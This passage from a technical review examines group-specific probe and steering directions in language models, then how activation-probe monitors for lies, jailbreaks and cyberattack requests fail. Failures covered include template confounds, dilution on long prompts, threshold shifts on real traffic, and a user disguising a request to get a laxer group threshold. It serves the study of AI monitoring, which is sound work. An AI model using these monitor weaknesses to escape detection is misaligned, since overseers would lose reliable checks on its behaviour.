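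CARE's shared direction also worked on groups that were not in its training data. Karlekar and colleagues tested the toxicity probes on statements about five such groups: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and was the best probe in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons.

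The test on harmful requests used 400 prompts from another dataset, WildGuard. In Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. In Qwen2.5-7B, it led by only 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points at the two layers tested. Using group information did not improve detection in either model. In Gemma-2B, adding the residual lowered accuracy to 64.7%, although it made steering slightly stronger.

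### When the residual encodes the group

The residuals did the most damage on grammatical number. The table shows the accuracy of five probes in Ministral-3B.

| Probe | Same mix as training | Balanced mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| Logistic regression with V-REx | 92.6% | 50.6% | 7.8% |
| CARE, shared | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
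| CARE, combined | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |

The difference in means had the same scores in two other models. Three models are unlikely to make identical mistakes about number, so the predictions from the difference in means appear to depend on the relative clause. The combined CARE probe has the same fault, even though it receives the correct group label.

The group offsets can explain this. In the notation of the earlier sections, a residual contributes

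r_g·h = r_g·a_g + y r_g·β_g + noise

The first term is the same for every prompt in the group. Because the constant b is shared, this term works as a separate threshold for each group. If 95% of a group's training examples are positive, the joint loss falls when this term raises all of the group's scores. If the group's activations contain no other information about the label, the best shift is the log-odds of 95%, or about 2.9. The shift improves predictions as long as the mix of positive and negative examples stays the same, but makes them worse if the mix reverses.

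The running example shows how a residual can make a working probe fail. With a shared direction of (1, 0), harmless prompts average 0 in both styles, and harmful ones average 2 if plain and 1 if role-play, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Adding a residual of (0, 1) for role-play raises the average score of harmless role-play prompts from 0 to 3 and that of harmful ones from 1 to 5. The plain prompts stay at 0 and 2 because their second coordinate averages zero. Harmless role-play now scores higher than harmful plain requests, so no single threshold works. If most role-play prompts in the training data are harmful, a threshold of 2.5 will still fit that data well, because it separates the two styles.

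To correct for the offset, one can subtract the group's label-balanced mean from h before applying the residual, or fit a threshold for each group on balanced data. Steering requires neither correction, because the offset doesn't affect a push along r_g. In Ministral-3B, the combined intervention made the opposite verb form more likely on all three test mixes, although the combined probe was useless on two of them.

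Residuals don't always encode the group this strongly. On the reversed mix, the combined probe was about as accurate as the shared one in GPT-2 (85.9% against 84.5% at layer 10), but much less accurate in Gemma-2B (12.8% against 68.5%).

Karlekar and colleagues tested whether residuals contain anything specific to their groups by scoring each example with the other group's residual. They used partly artificial data, which combined concept directions they chose with real GPT-2 activations as noise. Exchanging the residuals had almost no effect when the groups shared one direction, but it greatly lowered accuracy when their directions conflicted. With conflicting directions, the best combined probe was 96.4% accurate on reversed data, compared with 54.1% for logistic regression. A simpler method, which fits a pooled logistic regression and then adds group corrections, reached 92.8%.

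A drop in accuracy after the exchange would be harder to interpret on real activations, because a residual that supplies only an offset could also cause one. The AUROC within each group would again distinguish the two cases.

### Do the group labels matter?

CARE's shared direction held up much better than the other probes, but the group labels may not be the reason. In one experiment on grammatical number, Karlekar and colleagues flipped a random share of the group labels within each combination of group and concept label. When they flipped half, which made the group labels pure noise, the shared direction's accuracy on the reversed mix only fell from 77.6% to 75.0% in Ministral-3B and rose from 83.5% to 88.0% in GPT-2. Ordinary logistic regression scored 7.2% and 19.2%, respectively, in the main experiment.

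The researchers expected this stability because the shared direction is meant to capture what the groups have in common. But if random labels work as well as real ones, CARE's advantage over logistic regression on this task can't come from comparing the groups. It may come from training two perpendicular vectors at once, so that one captures the relative clause and the other captures number. With random group labels, Ministral-3B's combined probe was still only 5.1% accurate on the reversed mix, so the residuals must have captured the clause even though the labels carried no information about it. Training a shared vector and a single residual without groups would test this explanation.

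Neither the main results nor the appendices include the simplest remedy for the composition effect, which is a probe that averages the within-group differences or subtracts each group's mean. Such a probe would have had little data, because only about 15 of the 600 training examples for number are singular subjects with a relative clause, and about 15 are plural subjects without one. With the fixed-effects weights from the previous section, the average within-group difference would be about as noisy as a difference estimated from 114 balanced examples, which may be enough for a strongly encoded concept.

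Three of the rival probes used the group labels, each training a single direction with V-REx, IRM or GroupDRO. They barely outperformed logistic regression, probably because a linear classifier in a space of 768 or more dimensions can fit all 600 examples perfectly, including the rare ones. Every group's loss is then close to zero, which leaves these methods almost no difference between groups to equalise.

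### Residuals of fixed length

Partial pooling would give a group with little data a small residual. CARE gives every residual a length of one, regardless of how many examples the group has or how much it differs from the others. The residual is perpendicular to the shared direction, which also has length one, so their sum lies at 45 degrees to each. Every group's combined direction therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction, which is far too low for groups that nearly agree, such as the languages in Scherbakov and colleagues' stories.

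In the toxicity data, each of the seven smaller target groups has about 18 training statements, so its residual is probably mostly noise, yet it gets the same weight as the shared direction. On test data with all eight groups equally represented, adding the residuals lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 73.8% in Ministral-3B but raised it from 61.5% to 68.0% in one layer of GPT-2. An alternative is to multiply each residual by a weight estimated from the data, like w_g in the previous section.

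### Clusters instead of group labels

The groups are often unlabelled. In that case, a clustering method can divide the activations into regions, compute a direction for each, and choose one according to where a new activation lies.

If one clusters the positive and negative examples separately, one also has to decide which clusters to pair. Suppose a negative cluster comes from group g and a positive one from group k. The vector between their centres is

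(a_k + β_k) − a_g = β_k + (a_k − a_g)

If g and k are the same group, the offsets cancel and the vector is the within-group direction. Otherwise, the vector contains the difference between the two groups' offsets, as an unbalanced pooled direction does.

*IDEEA* pairs the clusters one to one so that the directions agree with one another as much as possible. It uses two to six clusters of each kind and works on individual attention heads where a probe detects the concept well. For every token, one version picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, and another picks the nearest cluster's direction.

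The main test was TruthfulQA, scored from 0 to 1 for answers that are both truthful and informative. Averaged over six models, the first version scored 0.75 and the unsteered models 0.60. A single difference in means at each head scored 0.66, as did a single vector whose layer and strength the researchers had tuned. The strongest competing method, which projects activations onto a subspace, scored 0.71. The first version improved on the unsteered models' scores by an average of 34.2%, compared with 17.4% for the strongest competing method.

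The gains varied across models. One of the two versions was the best method on four of the six models. More than half of the first version's lead over the single head directions came from Llama-2-7B, where the single directions raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the single directions did slightly better than the first version.

Combining each input's nearest positive cluster with its nearest negative one lowered the score by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster version. Requiring the directions to agree may help by avoiding pairs with large offset gaps. It also limits how much noise can make the directions differ, which is part of what shrinkage does.

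### Clustered optimal transport

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, offers another way to pair clusters. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) examined a method that uses it, CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), for toxicity. CHaRS matches each toxic cluster to one or more non-toxic clusters, which gives the toxic cluster a displacement. It then moves each token along a mixture of these displacements, with more weight on the clusters near the token.

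Makarov proved that these displacements always average to the pooled difference in means when each toxic cluster counts in proportion to its size. Let p_i be the share of toxic examples in cluster i, μ_i the cluster's centre, and t_i the average of the non-toxic centres it goes to. Then

Σ p_i (t_i − μ_i) = Σ p_i t_i − Σ p_i μ_i = non-toxic mean − toxic mean

The first sum is the non-toxic mean because each non-toxic cluster is weighted by its share of the total. The pairing of clusters therefore does not affect the average. CHaRS can differ from a single vector only for tokens whose mixture weights differ from the cluster sizes.

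CHaRS stays close to those sizes with the settings in its published code. It uses four clusters of averaged texts, whose centres are all about equally far from any single token. The average push therefore differs from the difference in means by at most 2.7% of its length. When Makarov steered every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, the two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

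Makarov then built a map that could differ, using 32 clusters of individual tokens and giving most of the weight to the nearest ones. At the highest strength tested for every map, it left less toxicity than the difference in means, by 37–39% in Gemma and 51–61% in Granite. At equal toxicity, its text had 7–13% lower perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model). The absolute gain is small because the difference in means already removed 76–85% of the toxicity. At a third of that strength, the two methods did not differ significantly.

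Much of the gain may come from a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. Makarov also tested a map from the same clusters that shifts nearly every token the same way, because it weights all clusters about equally regardless of size. In both models, this map left about 30% less toxicity than the difference in means did. It can therefore account for about three quarters of the gain in Gemma and about half in Granite.

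In *IDEEA* also, the unweighted average of the matched directions equals the pooled difference in means only if the clusters are equally large. Otherwise, small clusters get more weight than their share of the data, and part of the method's advantage could come from that reweighting. Steering every input with this unweighted average would show how much.

### Blending by reliability

The existing method closest to partial pooling, from *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is for models that answer questions about images. It uses 128 example questions for each of four tasks: spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. For each question, it computes the difference between the model's activations for a correct and a wrong answer. It groups each task's questions into five clusters by the activation at the end of the question, before any answer. Both answers belong to the same question,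 so the pairing problem doesn't arise.

The method represents each cluster by its most central question and uses that question's activation difference as a steering direction. A single difference is noisy, so the method blends it with a smoothed version. The smoothed version is the cluster's average difference plus the part of the question's own deviation that lies along the cluster's eight main directions of variation. The weight on it is

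0.80 − 0.75 × reliability

where reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for clusters that are large, compact and similar to the new question. At a reliability of 0.5, the smoothed version gets a weight of 0.425. A new question receives a mixture of the blended directions from its three nearest clusters.

Like the formula for w_g, this moves less reliable estimates further towards an average. But it uses each cluster's own average, so data from other clusters doesn't improve the estimates for a small one, and it sets the weight by a fixed rule instead of from estimated variances.

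In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the method raised average accuracy over the four tasks from 50.9% to 68.0%, compared with 49.7% for a single difference in means. Removing the reliability-based blending lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point, whereas using one cluster per task lowered it to 39.5%, so the benefit came from choosing among clusters. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the method improved accuracy only from 77.4% to 80.8%.

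Chen and colleagues attribute the single vector's failure to conflicting directions. The average cosine was 0.03 among the five clusters for distance questions and 0.06 for depth. But each direction is a difference computed from one question, and noise alone can bring the cosine between two such differences close to zero. A better test would compare the clusters' average differences and use split halves to correct for noise.

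The directions may also contain features of the answers themselves, such as their wording. To check this, the researchers built directions without answers by contrasting an instruction to use the image with one to ignore it. Steering with these directions lowered accuracy on validation questions from 47.3% to 22.0%. The researchers tried only one pair of instructions, so other answer-free directions might still work.

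### Curved paths and conditional steering

The concept direction may also change gradually across activation space instead of jumping from one cluster to the next. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) use a nonlinear version of principal component analysis for this case. They map activations into new coordinates that include products of the original ones, add the difference in means there, and map the result back. A straight step in the new coordinates is a curved path in the original space, so the change to an activation depends on where it starts.

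To show that activations lie on a curved surface, they trained neural networks to compress the activations into a few coordinates. For pairs of activations, they then divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. The ratio was well above 1 for many pairs and differed between concepts. However, even a flat surface could give a ratio of 3 if the network triples all distances when it converts the coordinates back into activations, so the result is weak evidence of curvature.

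In artificial data on a sphere, the curved method stayed about three times closer to the surface than linear steering when the curvature was high. Raval and colleagues also report consistent improvements over linear steering on behaviours such as power-seeking in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. These improvements don't show whether the concepts have distinct groups with different directions.

Conditional activation steering is simpler because it uses one steering vector and varies only when that vector is added. It compares the prompt's activation with a second vector that represents a condition, such as a request for legal advice, and adds the steering vector if the similarity passes a threshold.

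Gating the pooled vector can prevent anti-steering but can't help the group that the vector harms. In the earlier steering example, the pooled vector changed the log-odds of refusal by +1 on plain prompts and by −0.5 on role-play prompts, and 70% of the prompts were plain. A perfect gate that steers only plain prompts raises the average effect from 0.55 to 0.70. If the gate misclassifies 10% of the prompts in each group, the average is about 0.62. The role-play prompts get no benefit in either case, whereas their own direction would raise their log-odds by 0.2.

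### The cost of routing errors

A method that chooses among directions will sometimes choose the wrong one. The partial-pooling example in the previous section shows how often it must be right to beat pooling. The groups' true slopes in that example had a cosine of about 0.5 with one another. With 100 pairs per group, the cosine with a group's true slope was 0.91 for its own estimate and 0.71 for the pooled direction, and would be 0.46 for another group's estimate. Choosing a direction therefore beats pooling on average if the choice is right more than 56% of the time. With 20 pairs per group, a group's own estimate is no better than the pooled direction, so even always choosing correctly gains nothing over pooling.

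Routing in practice can be more accurate than 56%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the nearest of the 20 clusters belonged to the right task 76.7% of the time. But routing errors can do more harm than one would expect from the cosines. An extended version of their method uses a classifier to estimate which task a question belongs to and adjusts the directions accordingly. This version raised average accuracy from 68.0% to 76.1%, but lowered accuracy on depth questions from 99.6% to 90.4%. On those questions, the classifier assigned an average probability of 50% to distance and only 37% to depth. When the researchers applied the distance adjustment to every depth question, accuracy fell to 12.1%.

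They repaired most of the damage by moving the adjusted directions back towards the unadjusted ones whenever the classifier was unsure. Accuracy on depth questions returned to 99.6%, and the four-task average was 73.8%. A method that has to guess the group would need both this kind of shrinkage, which accounts for uncertainty about which group applies, and partial pooling, which accounts for uncertainty about the group's direction.

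### Compared with a well-tuned single vector

The table compares each method with a pooled difference in means, using the main results above. Higher is better except for toxicity.

| Method and test | Data for fitting | Difference in means | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, harmful requests from a new dataset (Gemma-2B) | 500 prompts with concept and group labels | 65.2% | 79.7% shared, 64.7% combined |
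| Matched clusters, TruthfulQA | Half of the questions, with labelled answers | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Blended clusters, questions about images (LLaVA) | 512 questions with answers and task labels | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| Clustered transport, remaining toxicity (Gemma, Granite) | 4,000 comments with concept labels | 0.025, 0.050 | 0.015, 0.020 |

Robertson and colleagues found that the layer and strength of a single vector matter a great deal, but only the test on TruthfulQA searched over both. For the questions about images, the researchers tuned the single vector's strength but chose the layer based on how well their own method worked there. Makarov varied the strength of the difference in means until its toxicity matched that of each map, which is a fair comparison at that layer.

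The evidence for using several directions is also weaker than the last column suggests, because some of the gain comes from better single vectors. CARE's shared direction is a single vector, and it accounted for all of the improvement in detection on the new dataset. In Makarov's experiments, a nearly constant push achieved at least about half of the reduction in toxicity. Future tests should therefore include the best available single vector, such as a balanced or centred one, as well as the pooled difference in means.

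## What do group differences mean for probes used as monitors?

A monitor is a probe that runs on a model's live traffic and raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Most monitors apply one direction and one threshold to every input. This can fail when groups differ in offset, which makes the common threshold too strict or too lenient for some groups, or in slope, which weakens or reverses the signal itself.

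### Shifted scores and weak signals

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the negatives (inputs without the concept) and group B the other 10%. A's scores centre on 0 without the concept and 2 with it, while B's centre on 2 and 4. All have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.27 gives 5% false alarms overall, but the groups fare very differently:

| Group | False alarms | Positives caught | AUROC within the group |
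|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 39% | 0.92 |
| B | 39% | 96% | 0.92 |

The probe ranks inputs equally well in both groups, but group B accounts for 79% of the false alarms and only 10% of the negatives. If 1% of the inputs in each group have the concept, about 1 in 4 alarms is correct in group A and about 1 in 40 in group B.

In a group with a weak slope, where scores centre on 0 for negatives and 0.5 for positives, the AUROC is 0.64. Even a threshold chosen for this group alone, at a 5% false-alarm rate, catches only 13% of its positives. If the positives centre on −1 instead, the AUROC is 0.24 and the same threshold catches fewer than 1%.

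The AUROC over all inputs can hide both faults. In the example with groups A and B, it depends on which group supplies most of the positives. If A supplies 90% of them, the pooled AUROC is 0.89, slightly below the 0.92 within each group. If B supplies 90% of them, it rises to 0.98, because most comparisons are then between a positive from B and a negative from A, whose scores are 4 apart on average. With that second mix, a probe that detected only the group, with scores centred on 0 in A and 2 in B regardless of label, would still reach 0.84.

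*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for lie detectors. The study asked Llama-3.3-70B factual questions, either with an ordinary assistant prompt or with a prompt that gave it a persona, such as a flat-earther. Every true answer came from the assistant prompt and every false one from a persona prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label. Most of the existing probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. When both the true and the false answers followed the persona prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, although a third's barely changed (0.906 to 0.901).

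Besides the prompt, another possible cause of these failures is that the probes partly detect disobedience. A true answer from a flat-earther disobeys the instructions, so such a probe would score it as a lie. In a separate test where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on simple facts, with a third of the examples taken from prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly. Obedient answers in the training data were no longer reliably true, and the new probe scored 0.976 when both answers came after the persona prompt. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes passed all three of the researchers' tests for specific confounders almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona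 prompt.

### Thresholds on real traffic

A threshold set on test prompts can raise more false alarms than intended on ordinary users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, chose thresholds that gave 5% false alarms on 200 curated harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from two collections of real conversations. A linear probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) raised false alarms on 12–20% of the prompts in one collection and 15–26% in the other, depending on the model. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a shift of 0.5 to 1 standard deviation is enough to explain these rates. Part of the shift may arise because the probe's harmless training examples included instructions from the same curated source, which got unusually low scores.

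Choosing the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to 3–5%, but the share of jailbreaks caught, averaged over twelve types, fell from roughly 77–95% to 40–70%. The earlier detection rates had therefore depended on the extra false alarms. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught only 19–42% of jailbreaks.

Even the AUROC for each type of attack didn't reliably indicate how many attacks a probe would catch. In one model, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on one type but caught only 0.2% of it at the 5% threshold. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would have caught about half. This gap can occur when nearly all of a group's positives score just below the threshold. A monitor's results should therefore include the false-alarm rate and the share of positives caught in each group at the threshold it will use.

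Monitors for agents can also have a high AUROC but miss many positives at a low false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that catches 64% of positives at a threshold certified for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the concept is rare, a larger share of alarms are false. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that if a detector of failed agent runs has a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of its alarms are correct when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct when 1% of runs fail.

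### Probes across kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found large differences in slope, or at least in how well a probe's direction fits each kind of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction. With a standard pair of instructions, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten deception datasets.

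| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Choosing the best probe on the test data inflates the last figure. But the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between kinds of deception are therefore at least partly real.

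Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to specific threats instead of looking for a universal detector. Their experiments don't establish this, because they trained each candidate universal probe on a single pair of instructions, not on several kinds of deception. Probes trained on the ten datasets themselves had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations contained the necessary information. Ying and colleagues' joint probe succeeded, which is another reason to try training on several kinds of deception at once.

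At the other extreme, Nyoma (2026) reports perfect transfer in *Rift*. A linear probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B's honest and false answers about geography had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history. Another probe, trained on English lies about capital cities, had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the others.

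Nyoma warns that a shared template may explain the transfer between topics, because every lie followed the same role-play instructions and every honest answer followed a short direct question. The same concern applies to the languages if they shared the template. Testing on a new topic or language can't expose the problem, because the template separates lies from honest answers in every group. This difference in prompts becomes part of each within-group direction β_g, so balancing the groups or subtracting their means wouldn't remove it.

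Nyoma also tested probes on lies from a different template, a bluffing game. AUROC averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. The probes had evidently learned more than one template's wording, but both templates told the model to deceive, so the probes may have detected that instruction. Prompt length may also explain some of the transfer between families. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts, transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, though it is unclear whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

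### Changes of length, language and source

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in Gemini. Each probe used a single threshold for all groups of inputs, which included short prompts, multi-turn conversations and prompts of up to a million tokens.

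| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Linear, highest running average | 13.6% | 11% | 2% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 9% | 1% |
| Rolling attention, trained on short prompts | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens in a long prompt causes a slope fault. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 supplies only 1/9,000 of the average, so harmful and harmless prompts get almost the same score. Using the highest running average avoids this dilution but causes an offset fault, because a long prompt has more chances of a high score. If single-token scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2 standard deviations above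 the mean, and the highest of a million would average 4.9. Switching to the highest running average also raised the false alarm rate on harmless conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training on long prompts largely fixed the probe's trouble with them, but multiplied the cost of training by 22. A rolling version, which takes the highest weighted average across windows of ten neighbouring tokens, worked almost as well without long training prompts. But it missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, so its success on long prompts didn't carry over to other new kinds of input.

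*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that language and length mattered much less. Its probes detect whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, for example because someone needs medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in four languages and with various lengths, tones and styles. Probes trained on one language, length, tone or style worked about as well on the others. The examples were at most a few hundred words long, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on Gemini.

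Moving from GPT-4o's examples to outside data caused more problems. On six outside datasets, the best probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. On social-media posts about mental health, it did worse than almost all the language models tested for comparison, and the researchers don't know why. The same score also corresponded to different probabilities of high stakes in different datasets, as one would expect if offsets differed. The researchers had varied language and tone but not the source of the text. In Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, too, the generator affected concept directions more than the language did.

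### Reporting by group and leaving groups out

Reporting results for each group is the simplest remedy, but it requires enough data from every group. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% for every group therefore takes about 300 harmless inputs from each, with no false alarms. For small groups, a report should give a confidence interval as well as a percentage.

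One can estimate a probe's performance on an unseen group by training on all groups but one, testing on the group left out, and repeating this for each group. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with a difference in means for rule violations and unsafe content in eleven datasets. The mean AUROC on the left-out dataset was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for a direction fitted to that dataset. Results ranged from 0.549 for law to 0.917 for medicine, so the mean is a poor guide to performance on any particular new group. A model that used only word counts also averaged 0.728.

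These tests can be too easy if the training data still includes data similar to the left-out group. When Sadhu and colleagues left out all the safety datasets, or all the compliance datasets, the AUROC fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48). The left-out data should therefore differ from the training data as much as the inputs expected in deployment do. CARE's shared direction passed an easier version of this test, on new demographic groups within the same toxicity task.

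Group-balanced training removes the composition effect, but it needs labelled positives from every group, which are often the hardest examples to find. It also doesn't guarantee equal offsets, so one still has to check the threshold in each group.

### A threshold for each group

In the example with groups A and B, separate thresholds of 1.64 and 3.64 give 5% false alarms and catch 64% of positives in each group. Choosing them requires only harmless inputs, which are usually plentiful. Sadhu and colleagues found that using a fixed threshold across domains gave false-alarm rates of 77–94% when they aimed to catch 95% of positives.

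A threshold set from a small group's scores is unreliable. With 19 harmless inputs, putting the threshold at their highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average, but there is a 14% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%. If the scores have the same spread in every group, estimating only the small group's mean and shifting the common threshold accordingly works better. With 20 harmless inputs, the mean has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations, so the false-alarm rate would typically be between 3% and 8%. Partial pooling can improve this estimate too, and it is much easier for a single number than for a direction with thousands of entries.

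Using separate thresholds to equalize false-alarm rates can also catch fewer positives overall. If B supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the common threshold catches 90% of all positives and the separate ones only 64%. Coming from B rather than A raises an input's log-odds of the concept by log 81, or 4.4. Each unit of score raises them by 2, so group membership is equivalent to 2.2 units, slightly more than B's offset of 2. The thresholds that catch the most positives are therefore almost equal for the two groups. But the common threshold has this advantage only while B supplies most of the positives, and it causes frequent false alarms for people in B with harmless requests.

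Separate thresholds work less well when some group labels are wrong, but they still help. If the system assigns 10% of each group's inputs to the other group, B's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 11%, compared with 39% under the common threshold. The share of A's positives that the probe catches falls from 64% to 58%. Deliberate mislabelling is more dangerous. If a user can disguise a request from A so that it gets B's threshold but keeps the same score, the chance of catching it falls from 64% to 5%.

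### One joint probe or several

If the slopes differ between groups, a monitor needs a better direction or several probes. Running one probe per group and raising an alarm if any of them fires avoids the need for group labels, but it increases the overall false alarm rate. Ten independent probes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag about 40% of harmless inputs. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each probe's rate can be only about 0.5%, which lowers the share of positives it catches in its own group.

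Suppose there are ten groups with equal offsets, the noise is the same in all directions, and each group's positives and negatives lie two standard deviations apart along that group's direction. The table compares ten specialised probes with the average of their directions, at a total false alarm rate of 5%.

| Cosine between any two groups' directions | Ten probes, alarm if any fires | One averaged direction |
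|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% caught | 16% caught |
| 0.5 | 45% caught | 44% caught |

With a perfect group label, each input could go only to its own group's probe, which would catch 64%. Without such a label, the specialised probes have a clear advantage over the joint probe when the directions are unrelated, but almost none when the cosine between them is 0.5. This calculation assumes that all ten directions are known exactly. In practice, each specialised probe has less training data, which favours the joint probe.

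A single jointly trained probe is the better choice when the groups' directions are fairly similar, or when most groups have few labelled positives and no reliable group label at run time. It is also a sensible default for unseen groups, since there is no reason to expect a probe specialised for another group to suit them. Separate probes make more sense when a well-labelled group has a direction nearly unrelated to the others, or when its AUROC is still low after joint training. Adding a specialised probe for that group alone and keeping the joint probe for everything else limits the extra false alarms.

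A second model can correct some of a probe's false alarms. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the estimates had large uncertainty. But the second model can help only with inputs the probe sends it. The linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks probably gave most of them scores typical of harmless prompts, so few would have been sent on.

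### Inputs unlike any known group

A probe can give an unfamiliar input a confident score, so detecting such inputs requires a separate alarm. One option is to measure the distance from the input's activation to each known group's mean, in units of the noise, and raise an alarm if the nearest mean is too far away. The threshold might be set so that 99% of known inputs fall below it.

Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so this alarm can produce many false positives. If 2% of traffic comes from new harmless groups and the alarm detects all of it, the alarm flags about 3% of traffic in total, including the 1% of familiar inputs beyond the threshold. That is three times as many false positives as a monitor set to a 1% false positive rate would produce by itself. The alarm can also miss a new group that differs from the known ones only in its slope, because the group's harmless inputs would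 look familiar.

The alarm is therefore more useful for deciding which examples to label next than for blocking requests. Labelling can start with a small set, because McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment data improved their probes. Until those labels exist, the known groups are the best guide to a new group.
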